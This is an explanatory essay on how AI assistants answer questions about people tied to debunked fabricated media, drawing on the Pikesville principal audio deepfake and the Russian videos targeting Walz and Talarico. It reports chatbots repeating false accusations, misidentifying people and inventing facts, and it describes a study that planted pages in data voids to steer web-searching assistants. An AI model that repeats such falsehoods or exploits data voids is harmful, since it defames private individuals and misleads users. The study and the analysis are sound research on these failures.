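# How an AI assistant should answer questions about people tied to debunked fabricated media

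## The people, the questions and how an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that answers questions in prose, often after searching the web. People use these programs to look up other people, some of whom are publicly known only for something that never happened. Fabricated media are audio, images, video or news pages made or altered, usually with AI, to show an event that did not occur. They often include a real person's name, face or voice. A police force or a fact-checker may later debunk the item, which means showing that it is false with evidence anyone can cite. The person's name can remain associated with the item even after it is debunked, and the assistant has to respond when a user enters that name.

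In a hypothetical case, a clip spreads of a small-town pharmacist refusing insulin to a customer and laughing. Two days later, the pharmacy releases its camera footage from that afternoon, and the police confirm that the clip was generated by software. A month later, a user pastes a woman's name into an assistant and asks whether she is the pharmacist from the insulin video.

A bare yes or no can easily mislead here. If the forger copied the woman's face and voice, "yes" suggests that she laughed at a diabetic customer, while "no" hides the fact that the clip shows her likeness. If commenters only guessed her name, "no" is correct. The right answer depends on how she became linked to the clip, which the assistant can't tell from the question.

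### How a person can be tied to a fake

A person's link role is the way they are tied to a fake. Most people in these roles are private individuals, meaning they have not sought a public role and have few ways to answer a falsehood publicly.

An impersonated person is someone whose voice, face or name the forger uses to pass off invented words or acts as theirs. In the example, this is the pharmacist. An accurate answer about her has to say both that the clip purports to show her and that she did not do what it shows, because an answer that omits the second fact accuses her of doing it.

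A depicted person supplies only an appearance to a fabricated clip. Suppose the forger took the face from a stranger's holiday photograph and gave the character another name. Most viewers don't know who the stranger is, so an assistant that names her creates a link that wasn't in the clip. Lead Stories' *FAKE Videos Saying Bus Driver Was Hit By Rock Thrown By Children* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the story circulated with different names for the driver and pictures from unrelated cases.

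A side character is someone named in passing. For example, the fake pharmacist might say that a colleague, whom she names, told her to turn customers away. A debunking usually deals with the main figure and may never mention the colleague, so an assistant has less evidence for clearing the colleague, even though the clip accuses her too.

A person is misidentified when viewers put their name to a figure in a clip who is someone else or does not exist. Rumours can also misidentify people without a clip. According to a NewsGuard report in the AI Incident Database, after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in 2025, a rumour falsely named a man as the suspect, and users asked the chatbot Grok whether it was true. When asked about a misidentified person, the assistant needs to say that they have no connection with the event, but proof that a clip is fake does not by itself show whose name people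 wrongly attached to it.

The maker of the clip differs from the other people involved because the damaging link may be true. An assistant would be wrong to deny a true link or to treat a convicted forger as another victim of the clip. The answer also has to distinguish between suspicion, charge and conviction, and state whichever one the evidence supports.

Some fakes also name a person who does not exist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1330* records a reportedly AI-generated story about a Boy Scout who vanished in 1989 and reappeared in 2001. The story spread from a YouTube channel to TikTok videos and AI-written blog posts, and misled millions. The correct answer to a question about the boy is that he never existed. Real people may share his name, though, and an assistant that offers one of them as the match misidentifies a real person.

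### Four forms of question

Users ask about these people in different ways. They usually ask "Who is in this?" with an image or a link, and the question presupposes that there is somebody to name. When they ask "Did this person do it?", they supply both the name and the allegation and want a verdict. When they ask "Who made it?", the honest reply is often that nobody has established this. An open name question, such as "Tell me about this person", does not refer to the fake. If an assistant brings up the fake anyway, it makes an unprompted mention, and whether it should is one of the harder problems in this area.

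The form of the question matters partly because a presumption in it can lead a model to give a false answer. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 plausible terms and names for things that do not exist and asked six fairly small open models about them. They measured how often the models failed to abstain, where abstaining means declining to assert an answer because the evidence is too weak. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The data excluded people, so extending the result to human names is a guess, though a fairly natural one, since "Who is the driver in this video?" also presumes there is a driver.

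### What training leaves behind

An assistant starts from what its language model learned in training by predicting text across an enormous collection of documents. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, describes what the model stores as statistical associations between a subject, a property and a value, such as a person's name, "occupation" and "pharmacist". The model has no separate record for each person. Many documents reinforce each association for a celebrity, but people who rarely appear in the documents tend to blur into clusters, which makes it hard for the model to reconstruct details specific to any one of them.

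Models often fill such gaps with guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays to explain why. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates to choose from and only one right date. They prove that a model's rate of generating false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would err in sorting valid statements from invalid ones, minus correction terms that are small in cases like this. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for that response, so guessing raises scores. When instructed to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3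 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts.

Models carry some signal of which people they have information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, located directions in a model's internal activity that track whether it recognises a name. Altering these directions could make the model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent attributes for things it did not. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, compared eight models on 100 famous people and 100 made-up names, and found that answers converged on a single value much more for the famous people. But models also converged on wrong values, and sometimes inferred a person's traits from the name alone.

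The few documents that mention a person tied to a fake clip may all be about the clip, including the debunkings, so the strongest association with their name may be something they did not do. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a model that has to choose whether Fermi or Einstein did *not* formulate special relativity. The association between Einstein and relativity can be strong enough to override the negation. They wrote 2,925 questions in which one decisive fact separates two similar scientists, and tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on them without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. Many errors came on questions where the model got both relevant facts right when asked about them separately. Fame did not explain the pattern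 either, which suggests that the errors come from learned associations between a particular person and a particular attribute. Those models are no longer the newest, and the study included no private individuals, but the same mechanism is a concern for anyone whose name appears mostly beside a hoax.

### Looking things up

The same experiment suggests that adding relevant information to the prompt reduces these errors. When Hu and colleagues included both scientists' profiles, the worst error rate fell to 3.4%. Retrieval similarly adds information when a user asks a question. The model writes one or more search queries, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the system puts text from some of them into the prompt. The model then drafts its answer from that text, with or without links.

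The answer can therefore only be as good as the pages it draws on. A private individual's name is often close to a data void, a search term for which little reliable material exists, so that false pages dominate the results. The void is probably at its worst in the first hours after a clip spreads, when many people are searching and no official account exists. To measure how exposed assistants are, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 data voids, published one page of their own for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their material appeared in 31% of the answers. When an assistant cited or used it, it added a warning only 26.8% of the time, and a sceptical tone in the question made little difference. Someone scanning a page of search results might notice that it held only blogs and forums, but an assistant's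 fluent paragraph hides this.

Search also makes assistants less likely to abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Correct abstention was lowest on underspecified questions, where it fell from 27.7% to 22.0%. Their example is "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. A name that fits several people poses the same problem. But models correctly abstained more often when the retrieved pages contained evidence against an answer, which is roughly what a good fact-check provides.

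An assistant can confuse people who share a name even when the pages it reads are accurate. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark on historical figures of the Mongol world, includes a test of whether the small model Qwen3-8B could identify if two records described the same person. In all 13 of its errors, the model treated two different people as one. In ten of those cases, it had answered correctly from context alone but changed its answer when the names were added.

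### Reading an uploaded image

If the user uploads a picture or video frame, the model converts it into an internal representation that it processes alongside the text. It then makes separate judgements about whether the image is genuine, what it shows, and who is in it, and any one of these can be wrong even if the others are right.

Chatbots have a poor record on the first. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard showed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok unwatermarked videos from OpenAI's generator Sora, and the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated in 78% to 95% of cases. The British fact-checker Full Fact recorded the same kind of failure with still images, and also saw chatbots place genuine footage in the wrong country.

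Whether an assistant names a face depends partly on policy. *MMPB* (2025), a study of image questions about particular people, reports that GPT-4o replied "Unknown" even after seeing a reference photograph. GPT-4o's explanation was that developers train such models not to match faces to names, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence. Assistants do sometimes name faces. The Express Tribune's *From politics to pop culture — AI gets it wrong* reports that Grok misidentified two American political commentators as two film actors. Even an assistant that refuses to match faces can get an identity from a caption on the clip or a name in the user's question.

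### The final wording

The model then turns all this into sentences, and it can introduce an error even if every earlier step was correct. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, sort false statements about people into eight kinds: errors of fact, role, relation, identity, time, location, context and inference. Merging two people who share a name is an identity error. Describing the contents of a fake clip as real events is close to what they call a context error. Their example is a model that mistakes a line from a Bob Marley song for something he said in an interview.

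Their example of a role error is a German court reporter. In August 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered as a journalist. It also gave out his address and phone number, a detail Ibrahim (2026) reports too in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*. His name did appear next to those crimes in print, but the answer got his role in them wrong. Microsoft then added an output filter, a check on the finished text, which stopped Copilot from using his name at all. Magnussen and Böhme object that this can keep readers and employers from finding a journalist's actual work.

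### Four aims and four policies

A developer deciding how an assistant should answer has at least four aims. Accuracy means that each statement is true and that the answer as a whole leaves a true impression. Privacy means not exposing or assembling personal details without good reason. Search makes this more pressing because an assistant can gather a person's scattered public traces into one profile, as *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes. Magnussen and Böhme would count a false statement as a privacy harm too. Avoiding defamation means not giving the user a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. Avoiding amplification means not repeating a falsehood, even to deny it, in a way that spreads it further or ties it more firmly to a name.

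These aims can conflict in the pharmacist's case. To explain her connection with the clip completely and accurately, an assistant has to repeat the allegation. If it doesn't mention the clip, it avoids repeating the allegation but may leave the user believing that she did it.

The assistant can follow one of four policies. It can decline to discuss the woman whose name the user pasted. It can explain that the insulin clip is fabricated but say nothing about her. It can say briefly that the clip is fake and that she did not refuse anyone insulin. Or it can give a full, sourced account of what the clip showed, how she is linked to it, who debunked it and how, and what investigators have established about its maker.

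The choice depends on how the user asks. A user who writes only "Tell me about her" hasn't mentioned the clip, so even the one-sentence correction would bring it up unprompted.

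## The faked recording of a Maryland school principal

An assistant principal in Maryland has been in a similar position since January 2024, when a fabricated recording of her boss, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, went viral. The voice in the recording seems to be complaining to someone with her first name.

### Three months without a finding

The clip appeared on social media on 17 January 2024. It ran for 42 seconds, according to NCJA, an American criminal justice association, and sounded like a secret recording of the principal insulting Black students, Jewish residents and his own staff. Within hours, one version had nearly two million views, about 60 times the population of Pikesville, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. NDTV reports that an activist with nearly a million followers on X demanded that the school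 system fire the principal, and admitted months later to having been fooled.

The head of the principal's union told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the principal had not made the remarks and that the union believed the voice was AI-generated. The school system said it could not yet confirm whether the recording was real, but its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, called the statements in it "deeply disturbing".

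Many of The Banner's readers thought the denial was an excuse, according to the BBC. They had some reason for suspicion, since a cybersecurity specialist told The Banner that he had seen chief executives and public officials blame AI for comments attributed to them. The clip was also hard to recognize as fake by listening. It had no video that could have revealed the fakery, and it included school jargon and staff names that an outsider was unlikely to know. One Baltimore resident compared it with real recordings of the principal, thought the voices matched, and shared it. He told the BBC that people believed it mainly because it felt true, and that it reminded him of racism he had experienced.

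The union hired experts to examine the audio. According to The Banner, the principal later alleged in a lawsuit that within 48 hours the union had given the school system an analysis showing the recording was at least substantially altered. But police had announced nothing, and KTNV's *Principal says recordings of derogatory remarks were not his voice* reported that officials and technical experts were still unsure. An assistant answering questions that February had no good basis for calling the recording fake or genuine. It could have said that the principal denied making the remarks, that his union believed the voice was AI-generated, and that investigators had not reached a conclusion.

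That changed on 25 April 2024, when the county police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic", as Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI to make his boss* (2024) reports. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley who helped the police, said the outside analysts had only found the clip suspicious and unlikely to be authentic.

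Stronger evidence came out in court a year later. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025) report in *‘Life will never be the same’* that a second forensic specialist found traces of AI generation and signs that someone had added background noise to make the clip more convincing. Detectives needed nine months to get into the phone of the school's athletic director, and then discovered that he had searched for voice cloning, subscribed to a website that offered it, and uploaded a private conversation he had recorded with the principal in 2023. An assistant explaining why the recording is fake can now cite this evidence as well as the police chief's announcement.

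### What the athletic director's plea means

Police had arrested the athletic director on the day of the announcement. They said he wanted revenge on the principal, who was investigating a payment of $1,916 in school funds and had told him that his contract might not be renewed. The charges were stalking, theft, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness. On 28 April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, and a judge sentenced him to four months in jail. *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats* (Banerji, 2024) quotes the county's chief prosecutor as saying that the maximum sentence for that offence was six months.

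In an Alford plea, a defendant pleads guilty without admitting to the act. The name comes from a 1970 US Supreme Court decision, summarised in the Appellate Court of Maryland's *Bernard Gregory v. State of Maryland* (2025). Prosecutors charged Henry Alford with first-degree murder, and he pleaded guilty to second-degree murder. He testified that he had not killed anyone and was pleading guilty only to avoid the death penalty. The Supreme Court held that a defendant may knowingly accept a prison sentence even if he is unwilling to admit taking part in the crime.

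The Alford plea still leads to a conviction, but it does not settle every fact behind the charge. In *Rudman v. Maryland State Board of Physicians*, Murphy (2010) quotes a trial judge telling a defendant that an Alford plea is "a plea of guilty nevertheless". But Murphy, writing for Maryland's highest court, held that a licensing board could not revoke that defendant's licence without a hearing, because he had denied the alleged facts all along. The ruling is a limited guide to the Pikesville case, because the judge in *Rudman* had struck out the guilty verdict and granted probation instead.

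Several natural descriptions of the athletic director are therefore wrong or misleading. WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI to frame* reports that he "pleaded guilty", which is legally defensible, but most readers will take that as a confession. It would be worse to say that he admitted making the recording. In court he apologised and took responsibility "for my part", but he also said he had never meant to cause or spread harm, and a prosecutor complained afterwards that he was still not accepting full responsibility.

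Saying he was "convicted of making a deepfake" gets the offence wrong. Maryland legislators had considered a ban on impersonating people with AI that year, but the bill failed, Newsday reports. Listing the original charges without explaining that the plea covered only one of them would wrongly suggest that he was convicted of stalking and theft. "Allegedly" was right while he awaited trial, but it now understates the evidence and leaves out the conviction.

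An assistant might retrieve material that already contains errors of this kind. The OECD's *Baltimore Official Sentenced for AI Deepfake Framing of School Principal* (2025) has a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that describes fake "audio and video recordings" and a guilty plea. The original fake was audio only, although people who shared it added images. An assistant that relied on this summary would repeat the mistake about the video and probably also imply a confession.

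An accurate statement can still be short:

Police and prosecutors concluded that the school's former athletic director made the recording with voice-cloning software. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, disturbing school operations. This means he did not admit guilt but accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

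### His other conviction

Federal prosecutors also brought a case against the athletic director over different conduct. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, The Banner reported, and a judge sentenced him that November. The headline on Segelbaum's report of the sentencing (2026) identified him as the man at the centre of the AI case, so a search about the recording can easily bring up the federal case too.

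The federal conviction does not belong in an answer about the recording. The two cases are connected only because investigators found evidence for the federal case while searching his devices. The conviction has no bearing on whether the clip is fake and is not evidence that he made it.

Including the federal case also makes errors more likely. He entered an ordinary guilty plea in that case and an Alford plea over the recording, and the federal charge carried a minimum sentence far longer than the four months he received over the recording. A model that merged the two cases could write that he confessed to making the recording or received a long prison term for it. Reports on the federal case also name the principal to remind readers who the defendant is, so a careless summary could attribute the federal crimes to the principal, the same kind of error Copilot made about the German court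 reporter.

If a user asks instead who the athletic director is or where he is now, an answer that stopped at the four-month sentence would mislead. The assistant should also state his federal conviction separately, with its plea and date.

### The two colleagues' lawsuits

The athletic director impersonated the principal, and the evidence directly clears the principal. The sentencing judge said, "It is clear that he did not make that recording." Even so, the school system removed him from Pikesville High, and he received threats. He now runs another school in the county.

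In January 2025 the principal sued the school system, the athletic director and several others. According to The Banner, he alleged that the system had "refused to correct the record" despite the union's analysis, and that its superintendent had implied the clip was genuine by condemning the language in it. He also alleged that basic checks would have exposed false claims on the athletic director's résumé. The Banner reports that the parties settled later that year without disclosing the terms. An assistant can say the case settled, but it has no basis for saying he won or the school system accepted blame.

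The assistant principal is a minor figure in the case, since the clip doesn't imitate her voice and contains only a first name. In a lawsuit filed on 1 June 2026 and described by The Banner, she alleges that the public quickly concluded the speaker was addressing her. She alleges that parents and students then accused her of racism, that others called for her resignation, and that she received threats online. She is suing the athletic director, the school system and others on grounds including defamation and invasion of privacy, and she wants a public apology as well as damages. A complaint gives one side's account, so an assistant that repeats any of this should attribute it to her.

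The false claim about her is that she was in the room and heard her boss say these things. According to the principal's complaint, she told detectives that she was not present for any such remarks. The best correction is that the conversation never took place. An assistant that wrote "she is not the woman in the clip" would be guessing, because the forger may well have meant her, and it would leave open the possibility that another woman heard the principal say it.

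Official corrections did little for the assistant principal. In *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update*, Rogers (2024) told staff and families about the police finding and acknowledged how difficult the period had been for the principal and his family, but did not mention the assistant principal. Rogers also wrote that the school system would look into other employees named in the charging documents, without identifying them. A reader who already suspected the assistant principal could have taken this as a reference to her.

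The assistant principal also alleges that the top search results for her name refer to the clip. If she is right, an AI assistant that looks her up is likely to read mostly about something that never happened. News coverage of her lawsuit has probably added to those results.

### When the user has not mentioned the recording

Suppose a user gives the assistant principal's full name and asks only, "Tell me about her." The assistant could answer like this:

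> She is an educator who has worked as a school administrator in Baltimore County, Maryland.

Or it could raise the recording itself:

> She is an educator who has worked as a school administrator in Baltimore County, Maryland. In 2024 a fabricated recording of her school's principal went viral, and many people assumed she was the colleague he seemed to be talking to. The conversation never took place, and police found that the recording was made with AI.

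Both answers leave out where she works now. News coverage names the school, but she alleges that she changed jobs to "get out of the public eye", and an assistant has little reason to tell strangers where to find a woman who says she has received threats.

The second answer is better for a user who half-remembers the rumour. Some people still thought the recording was real well after the police finding. When a BBC reporter visited Pikesville in August 2024, a woman at a house opposite the school talked for several minutes as though it were genuine, until her husband reminded her that it was fake. The Baltimore resident who had shared the clip said he had spoken that same day to a friend who still didn't know. People like this may never ask whether the recording is real, because they think they already know, so the first answer leaves them believing it.

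Some people who look up an assistant principal by her full name are also probably parents or employers who have heard something about her. Others will run a web search next and find the clip anyway. They would be better off learning about the clip and the police finding together.

The first answer is better for a user who has never heard of the recording, because the second would introduce her to that user through a racist tirade she neither spoke nor heard. Experiments on corrections have found that a false claim can keep influencing people who know it is false, and the woman in Pikesville told the BBC she was still angry even though she knew the clip was AI-generated. Her reaction is only weak evidence about newcomers, because she believed the recording before she learned the truth, while a newcomer would get the claim and the correction together.

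The assistant principal's lawsuit can support either answer. She complains that the school system failed to correct the record, which suggests she wants people to hear the truth. But she also complains that her name leads people to the clip, and an assistant that raised it with everyone who asked about her would do the same. A public apology would mostly reach people who already know the accusation, while the assistant would bring it up with many who had never heard it.

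Suppose 100 people ask about her, 30 have heard of the recording, and 10 of those still think it is real. The second answer corrects 10 people and introduces 70 to the story. It does more good than harm only if the benefit of correcting one believer is more than seven times the harm of telling one newcomer. The assistant doesn't know the real figures, and they change. Believers were probably common among people asking in Baltimore County in the spring of 2024, and are likely to be rarer among people asking years later or from far away.

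Search engines have faced a similar choice. Google (2016) explained that its autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search, is designed not to complete a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms. Google has since pointed out that users can still type such a search in full, so the policy limits only what Google suggests. The comparison is imperfect because an autocomplete suggestion is too short to include a correction, while an assistant can add one. An assistant's unprompted mention of the accusation is therefore less harmful than a bare suggestion, though it still exposes the accusation to people who hadn't heard of it.

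The first answer seems the better default for the assistant principal, because her connection to the recording is slight and isn't evidence about her conduct. This default leaves some users who believe the recording is real uncorrected, though the answer's closing question reduces their number a little by inviting them to say what they have heard. If a user mentions the recording, or asks whether she is a racist or has been involved in any controversy, the assistant should give the full correction. It should never say that it found nothing else about her, because that would be false.

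An assistant has more reason to mention the recording when asked about her two colleagues. The principal's case made national news and led to a criminal conviction, and he spoke about it publicly in court. Almost anyone who looks him up will find the recording, so a brief mention that starts with the police finding probably protects him better than leaving it out. The athletic director's connection to the recording is well documented and a large part of why the public knows his name, so an answer about him should include it and describe his plea accurately.

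Many AI assistants list the pages they used, so leaving the recording out of an answer about the assistant principal also depends on the choice of sources. If those pages are about the recording, the user will learn of it from their headlines. The AI would need to rely on a page about her work instead, if it can find one.

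## Fabricated accusers in two American election campaigns

The forger in the Pikesville case impersonated the man he wanted to harm. In each of two videos from American election campaigns, the speaker instead posed as a real former student and accused a politician, once a teacher, of sexual misconduct. Each video wronged both the politician and the former student, and a correction written only to defend the politician can wrong the former student again.

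### The 2024 video about Tim Walz

Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota and the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2024, taught at a high school in the 1990s. On 16 October 2024 an account on X posted a four-minute video of a man who gave a name, said Walz had taught him, and made the accusation. The Washington Post (2024) traced the name to a man in Hawaii who had attended the school while Walz worked there.

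The makers took this man's name, school history and some details of his private life that made the story more believable, but they did not use his face. "It's obviously not me," he told the Post, pointing to the teeth, hair, eyes and nose. He showed reporters his driving licence and said he had never met Walz. The speaker also got facts about him wrong, for example by saying that his parents, who are still married, had divorced.

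Few people noticed the video until an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory reposted it several hours later. The Post found that the repost drew more than 5.4 million views in 22 hours. According to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database, the claims about Walz also reached MSN, Microsoft's news aggregator. An assistant could easily mistake their appearance there for independent confirmation.

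Experts disagree about how the video was made. Some X users called it a deepfake, meaning a video that imitates a real person with AI, because the picture seemed to warp around the man's mouth. Hany Farid, who had helped the police in the Pikesville case, blamed the warping on compression. He told Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, that he saw no sign of AI in the face or lip movements and only minor signs in the audio. He said someone was probably posing as the former student. Oren Etzioni, whose nonprofit makes a detection tool, told the Post that the footage was most likely real but the audio altered. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in New Zealand, told Williams that it was probably a deepfake. He noticed the upper and lower teeth merging and the eyebrows rising at odd moments, but warned that the low resolution made it hard to be sure.

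The video seems more likely to have been made with an actor than with AI. The AI Incident Database corrected its entry to say that the video was an impersonation made without AI. Darren Linvill, who heads a media forensics centre at Clemson University, said in 2026 that the makers had used a paid actor from West Africa. An assistant can avoid the dispute by calling the video "fabricated", which is true either way. "Deepfake" is probably wrong, and it suggests that the video showed the real man's face.

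On 22 October 2024, US intelligence officials attributed the Walz video to Russia. Michigan Public's *U.S. intel officials say Russia is behind attempts to smear Tim Walz* (2024) quotes an official who cited "several indicators of manipulation" and a resemblance to earlier "staged direct-to-camera videos". In one of those videos, a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris of injuring her in a hit-and-run. Private researchers, including the monitoring company NewsGuard, had already concluded that the Walz video was fake, as Fortune (2024) reported.

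### The 2026 video about James Talarico

James Talarico, the 2026 Democratic nominee for US Senate in Texas, taught at a San Antonio middle school from 2011 to 2013. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened, an X account posted two videos of a man who said he was a former pupil and accused Talarico of abusing him.

This time the video's makers seem to have taken the man's face as well as his name and school history. He told Lead Stories that somebody had probably used pictures and posts from his Facebook account (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). Talarico did teach him in sixth grade, but the former student said that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never abused him, and that Talarico "was a great teacher".

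The technical evidence is also stronger than in 2024. Lead Stories ran both videos through a commercial detector, which scored them as 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. These scores are not error rates, but the videos also had other signs of AI generation. The lips did not match the audio, the body and background stayed unusually still, and the voice was monotone. Farid also judged the video likely to be AI-generated, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

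YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that the threat intelligence company Alethea counted more than 850,000 views in the first 24 hours. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026) later put the total above 1.3 million. X took down the original posts and suspended the account, but MPR News reports that copies were still online a week after the first post.

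Private researchers attributed the video to Russia within a day or two. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, did so with "high confidence", and YAC News reports that Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agreed. Linvill made the attribution because the new videos resembled the operation's earlier ones and accounts sharing them had also shared its older material. As of 2 November, Shalev had found no statement naming Russia from the FBI, the director of national intelligence or the federal cybersecurity agency. When attributing the Talarico video to Russia, an assistant should therefore cite the researchers, though it can cite US intelligence officials for the Walz video.

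### Storm-1516

Researchers attribute both videos to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that Clemson's centre uncovered in 2023. According to Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe in *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, the operation picks a real person with a verifiable connection to a public figure, collects biographical details from sources such as yearbooks and alumni networks, and builds a false accusation around them. In February 2025 it did this to a French civil servant who had been a pupil of Brigitte Macron, the wife of France's president. He told NewsGuard, "I'm a victim in this case", and specified that he meant of the fake video.

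Accounts of who runs the operation vary. PolitiFact reports that Linvill and a colleague connect it to a Russian foundation with ties to the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind earlier Russian influence campaigns on social media. Meduza (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a unit of Russian military intelligence paid for the operation's servers and AI tools. Both accounts could be true. Meduza also reports that the operation produced fake stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before. If someone only wants to know whether the accusation is real, an assistant can attribute it to "a Russian influence operation" without explaining who runs it.

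### Why "the accuser lied" is wrong

Someone defending Walz or Talarico might say that the accuser lied. Most people would take "the accuser" to mean the man whose name the speaker in the video gave, and that man accused nobody. Saying this would falsely accuse a private individual of inventing a serious crime, and it could damage his reputation as badly as the video damaged the politician's.

Milder wordings have the same fault. "A former student's allegation was debunked" still implies that a former student made an allegation. "There is no evidence for his claim" implies that he made the claim and that it might be true. YAC News writes that the real former student "denied the allegations", which is accurate but easy to misread, because the person who denies an allegation is usually the person accused. "The video was made with AI" is true of the Talarico video, but a reader could still think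 that a real accuser had used AI to disguise himself.

In October 2026, another video attributed invented claims to a former intern of Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. She told the Associated Press, "It's my name, it's my reputation," and said the video harmed Brown too.

Fortunately, the fact that clears the former student also helps to clear the politician. Apart from Talarico, the former student is the person best placed to know whether the abuse happened, and he says it didn't. A good answer to "Did a former student accuse Talarico of abuse?" can rely on him:

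> No, the video is fake, and the man in it is not the former student he claims to be. The real former student told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that he isn't in the video and that Talarico, who taught him in sixth grade, never abused him. Researchers attribute the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation.

The answer doesn't name the former student, because the user can understand the correction without his name. If the user had asked, "Has Talarico been accused of abuse?", the answer would need a different opening, such as "Only in a fabricated video, as far as I can find." A plain "yes" would badly mislead, though it is defensible because the video did contain an accusation.

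The equivalent answer about Walz needs different facts:

> The video is fabricated, and the speaker is not the man he claims to be. The real man, who attended a school where Walz taught, told The Washington Post that he never met Walz. US intelligence officials said Russian influence actors created the video.

An assistant could easily mix up the two cases, because the plots are nearly identical and articles about the second often mention the first. If it said the Texas man had never met Talarico, anyone who found an old class photograph would have reason to distrust the whole correction.

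### The first day

The answer about Talarico depends on an interview that Lead Stories conducted the day after the videos appeared. Before that, anyone who searched for the accusation would have found little or no reliable information about it, a situation known as a data void.

There were two voids, one around the former student and one around the accusation. The former student was a private man, and so little had been published about him that posts about the video could soon outnumber everything else under his name. The web holds thousands of pages about Talarico, but none could have addressed this claim before somebody made it up, so a search combining his name with the accusation would mostly find people repeating it.

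*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a January 2025 Russian state media report that a Danish F-16 instructor had died in a missile strike in Ukraine. The instructor did not exist, and the only earlier trace of the name was an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Several chatbots repeated the story as fact. But when NewsGuard asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news outlets had covered heavily in many languages, every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

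An influence operation can also fill a void with its own pages. Before the 2024 election, the network behind Storm-1516 set up 171 websites posing as local American news outlets, by Huet and colleagues' count. A reader or an assistant that finds the same story on five of these sites may think five newsrooms have confirmed it.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, although the pages it cited did not mention the matter. Such mismatches are fairly common. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis in which one in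 nine claims in these summaries lacked support in the cited sources.

The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that chatbots should warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. That morning, an assistant could have answered:

> A video posted on X yesterday makes this accusation. I can't find any established news outlet that has confirmed it, or any confirmation that the speaker is who he says he is. The account that posted it was created last month.

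This answer doesn't call the video fake, because a lack of news coverage is weak evidence of that. Genuine accusers also sometimes speak first on social media, and an assistant that dismissed every uncorroborated accusation would be unfair to some of them. The answer also shouldn't name the speaker or say that "a former student" made the accusation, since nobody had yet established who he was.

### NewsGuard's audits

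Since 2024, NewsGuard has measured how often chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods. Its analysts pose as ordinary users, such as voters or worried parents, and put false claims from the company's database to leading chatbots. Sadeghi, an editor at the company, explains that they then record whether the chatbot repeats the claim as fact.

In the first audit, in July 2024, ten chatbots repeated Storm-1516 narratives 31.75% of the time. They often failed to identify sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda fronts. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Moscow-based websites that republish Russian propaganda. The chatbots repeated the claims a third of the time. By that May some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the narratives, citing other unreliable pages instead, so blocking a list of websites was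 evidently not enough.

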